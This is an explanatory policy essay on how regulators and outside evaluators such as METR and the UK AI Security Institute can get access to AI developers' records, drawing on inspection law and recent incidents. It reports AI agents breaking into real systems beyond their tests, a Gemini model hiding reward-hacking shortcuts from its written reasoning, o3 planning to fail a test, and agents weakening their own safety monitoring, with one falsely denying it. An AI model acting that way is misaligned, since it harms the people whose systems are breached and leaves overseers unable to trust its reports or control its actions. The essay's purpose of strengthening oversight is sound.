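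Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October looked weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

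Requiring a court's approval protects a developer from an official who bans a product for political reasons, a fair concern after the export controls of June. But it is hard to show from a test result that a danger is "imminent". If a model gives good instructions for making a virus, the danger may be serious even if no one can show that an attack is close. The government would also need the developer's records before going to court to prove its case, so the right to obtain them is at least as important as the power to block a product.

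Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also released a bipartisan discussion draft in early June, the Great American AI Act.

### Britain can search a carmaker but not an AI developer

Since 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, before their release. It relies entirely on agreements with companies, which can refuse, offer only the finished product, or withdraw a model before the tests are complete. The government said in 2024 that it would seek binding rules for the most powerful models.

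Voluntary access has worked better than this might suggest. The institute employs respected researchers, and companies get useful findings about weaknesses in their safeguards. Companies might also share more with a partner than with an authority that could fine them for what it found. But voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide, which is when a regulator most needs the records.

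British law is much tougher on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can make data-sharing a condition of authorising a vehicle. It can also demand information from the responsible company by notice, require people to attend interviews, and get a warrant to search premises. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. A company that gave British regulators the same incomplete account that Cruise gave NHTSA could be prosecuted for the omission itself. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

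The contrast exists partly because Britain requires government authorisation for self-driving cars but not for releasing AI models. A car can't legally drive itself on British roads until it is authorised, so Parliament could attach duties to that authorisation.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

A permit would matter even more in the United States, because the Constitution limits inspections. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. In most industries, an inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry.

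In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business owner refuses them entry. An inspector had arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho without a warrant or any complaint against the firm, and the owner turned him away. The Court sided with the owner, although the safety law allowed such visits. But it made the warrant easy to get, since the agency only has to show that a neutral inspection plan selected the business, and doesn't need evidence of a violation. The agency can also apply without telling the owner, so a visit can still be a surprise.

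There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court allowed the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
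3. The law must tell owners to expect inspections, and must limit their time, place and scope.

The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, with up to six months in jail for refusing. The Court struck the rule down because hotel owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before they had to comply. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard. The Court declined to add hotels, even though they also needed licences, partly because nothing about running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

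These cases would let a future American AI regulator demand logs in writing, as long as the developer could challenge the demand before a judge before facing a penalty for refusing. Congress could require developers to keep their evaluation logs for five years. The hotel owners in *Patel* challenged only their duty to show their register on the spot, not their duty to keep one. Surprise visits would need a warrant, but the regulator should be able to get one easily if it has published a plan for random inspections.

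An inspector permanently on site with free access, like those at nuclear plants, would be the hardest to arrange. Licensing could help. A detailed licensing law would make it easier to argue that AI development is closely regulated, and it is easier to show a serious public risk from a model that can design weapons than from a hotel. The government could also make access a condition of the licence, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court said it was not questioning licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale, so a compulsory test before a model's release looks fairly safe from legal challenge.

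An open-ended condition is more doubtful. Developers could argue that the government may not make them give up a constitutional right in return for permission to do business, and courts sometimes accept such arguments. A narrow condition would be easier to defend. It might let inspectors read the evaluation logs and incident records of licensed models during working hours, but not personnel files or plans for unrelated products. Congress would do well to write those limits into the law, because the third requirement in *Burger* depends on what owners can expect from reading it.

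## What have outsiders learned from AI developers' internal records?

Governments have barely begun to use their powers over AI developers, so most of the public evidence comes from companies that gave outsiders access by agreement or published their own failures. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has done much of the outside review, mostly at Anthropic.

### METR reads the unredacted risk report

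In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It rated the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on several claims. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. It expects little harm from the misbehaviour it already knows about, and it considers severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely". If a model did misbehave, Anthropic thinks its monitoring and other safeguards would be at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

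In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had rated it, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as the models improve. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

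Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. They didn't test the models, read transcripts or question staff for this review, so they were checking a fuller company account rather than raw records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and says none of them altered its conclusions.

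The fuller account included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to rate the company's monitoring lower than the public evidence suggested. In the public version, Anthropic admits that its monitoring misses some of its agents' work and that there are simple ways to switch it off. It withheld the details to keep them out of search engines and the text that future models learn from. That is a good reason, since a model that had read about the gaps might use them. METR could still tell readers that the full evidence was worse than the published evidence, without revealing the examples.

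METR also had some first-hand knowledge of the monitoring, because one of its staff had spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat it. The staff member found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to the review. Five days before the review came out, though, the company announced that it had started giving a METR team much wider access.

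### An incident that nobody had found

After reading internal documents, putting written questions to Anthropic and interviewing staff, METR agreed with the company that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026 it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, this time after reading an unredacted report that included five passages Anthropic cut from the public version (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

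In its March review, METR noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and worried that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks "without major incidents".

Anthropic already had a record of an incident involving an early version of the same model. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during hacking tests. Someone had set up the tests wrongly, so the models had internet access although they had been told they had none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they found a set the search had missed,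 which contained a fourth break-in from January.

The January incident happened in a test before the model's release, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use. But it is the kind of behaviour that METR was trying to assess in March, and the risk report couldn't have mentioned it because Anthropic didn't know about it yet. The company found the incident only because it had to prepare its records for someone else.

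Anthropic then ran a much wider search, using software to check roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The software flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is far better evidence than the first search provided, but Anthropic chose the search criteria and relied on its own model to judge the results. An outsider could test both by taking a random sample of the flagged and unflagged transcripts and having a different company's model review them.

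Anthropic's explanation changed as well. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked that statement back, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The transcripts were good evidence of what the models had done, but people could still disagree about why the models had done it.

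The August risk report disclosed another failure, this one in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, and for the next eleven months, The Next Web reports, the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. A regulator who knew only that the models had filters would have had no reason to suspect this, but a log of which conversations had passed through the filters would have shown it.

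### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR next set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because faster progress leaves less time to find problems in each new model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR's people worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

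METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A lot of uncertainty therefore remained after eleven weeks of good access, and METR said that even Anthropic's own researchers could plausibly interpret some of the evidence in several ways.

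Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, which they can't do from the single redacted sentence in Tesla's Cybercab file.

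The project also let outsiders compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately, as Brinsa (2026) does in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

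The public sentence was accurate as a best estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. The difference could matter for Anthropic's safety rules, which include an early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

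METR had also criticised the February edition of the same section, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see the effect of the criticism.

### When a government holds the logs

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need a developer's evaluation logs when it runs the tests itself. In 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual safeguards turned off and internet access deliberately turned on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published this finding on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

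Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October, and neither had to rely on the other's summary. But both had an interest in the conclusion, because Anthropic had made the model and the institute had chosen to connect it to the internet, which it no longer does as standard. A third party with the transcripts would be better placed to judge how much each was to blame.

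### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when?

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but it chose what to look for and what to disclose, so the total is a minimum. A growing number of cases might mean that its agents were getting worse or that the company was searching harder.

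The break-in at the Australian Medicare statistics portal is the best documented of OpenAI's incidents because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of the government's emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them for a timeline, and this table adds a few dates from press reports.

| Date in Canberra | What happened |
|---|---|
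| 19 June (still 18 June in California) | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally, after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where members of the public can report security problems |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email during a daily check |
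| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and alerts the national cyber security authorities |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

OpenAI took about 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had a chance to do so in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it.

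The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but Services Australia, which owned the server, took 12 days to ask for details. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted by Coker, thought the main lesson was how long both sides had taken to detect the break-in.

OpenAI's email also settles a small dispute about whether the agent wrote files to a government server. Albanese said it had when he announced the breach, but Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. In the email, sent two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told the agency that the agent created a small test file on the server and read it back, a detail it left out of its public account. Ministers released the email within a week of Albanese's announcement, so the public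 could compare it with what OpenAI had published.

Better access to OpenAI's records would have shortened only part of the delay. A right to request raw records would not have helped in June or July, because nobody knew there was anything to request. Random sampling would almost certainly have missed the breach. If one run among two billion contained it, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have had a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding it. A permanent inspector could have asked OpenAI to search every week for agents that had contacted outside systems without permission, which might have uncovered the breach sooner if the search worked. OpenAI did its own review only after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

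Standing access would have helped most with the 29-day delay that followed. An inspector who could read OpenAI's incident records would probably have seen this incident within a day or two of 12 August. A reporting deadline would have removed much of that delay at much lower cost.

Neither would have fixed the delay in the last nine days, while the news moved through the Australian government. That would have required a designated office for companies to notify, with someone there to read the message.

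### When the written reasoning leaves things out

Investigators often rely on a model's written reasoning to work out why it did something. For example, OpenAI's o3 wrote down its plan to fail a test, and testers learned of its intention by reading that plan. An accident at Google shows how training can make these records less reliable.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, described a training accident. During training, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Google wanted to penalize shortcuts, such as getting a program to pass its tests without doing the job, but it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by not taking a shortcut, or by taking one without writing about it.

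Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts and thought the training was working well. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The reasoning was a raw record, since the model produced it at the time and nobody edited it, but it was still an unreliable account of the model's behaviour. Hashing the log would not have helped, because the reasoning was already incomplete when it was logged.

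To count the unmentioned shortcuts, Google must have identified them some other way, presumably by looking at what the model did. A regulator should therefore ask for the model's commands and the files it changed as well as its reasoning, and check whether the reasoning matches them. It should also ask whether the company ever scored the reasoning during training, which only the training records would show. Google may not be the only company with this problem. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises one of Anthropic's disclosures as "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

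No outsider seems to have checked Google's figures. They are more believable than most company statistics because they describe a mistake, and Google had little to gain by inventing one. But they come from one training run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in other models.

A model's account of its own actions can also be wrong. ABC News reported that OpenAI described two cases in October in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. An investigator who questioned that agent without checking the logs would have got the wrong answer.

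### Access by invitation

The terms of these investigations varied a good deal.

| Investigation | What outsiders could examine | Who could block or cut the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Risks from AI agents working inside the four companies | No company had a right to approve publication |
| Outside researchers on the Hugging Face break-in | Seven agreed questions during six days at OpenAI's offices | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
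| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on the speed of research, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

In METR's two autumn projects at Anthropic, the one with deeper access led to the more heavily redacted report. This is understandable, since METR had seen more confidential information. It could also become a pattern, in which the public sees less of evaluators' evidence as their access grows. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this would be a poor way to develop safety standards. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might escape human control, so other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. An auditor's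 word might be enough for a question with an agreed test, such as whether a company ran its filters.

METR now has better terms at Anthropic than it had for the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises "employee-like access" and says METR will publish its results. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that six METR staff have company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis.

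Critics doubt that this makes METR independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR has too few people for the job and that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against capture, but readers can't know what a less friendly reviewer would have written.

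METR's repeated agreement that the risk was low is weak evidence, for the same reason that the small number of findings at Davis-Besse was weak evidence of safety. If Anthropic's methods could miss a high risk, a reviewer who relies on their results could agree that the risk was low even if it was high. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes similarly modest claims for the four-company study, which METR did not design to hold the companies robustly to account.

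These few cases prove that a developer's search can miss a break-in and that its public report can make its monitoring look better than it is, but they can't show how often either happens. They also provide no evidence about developers that have never let outsiders in, and those with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to offer access. Even Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses, whereas a nuclear operator can't turn away the NRC's inspectors.
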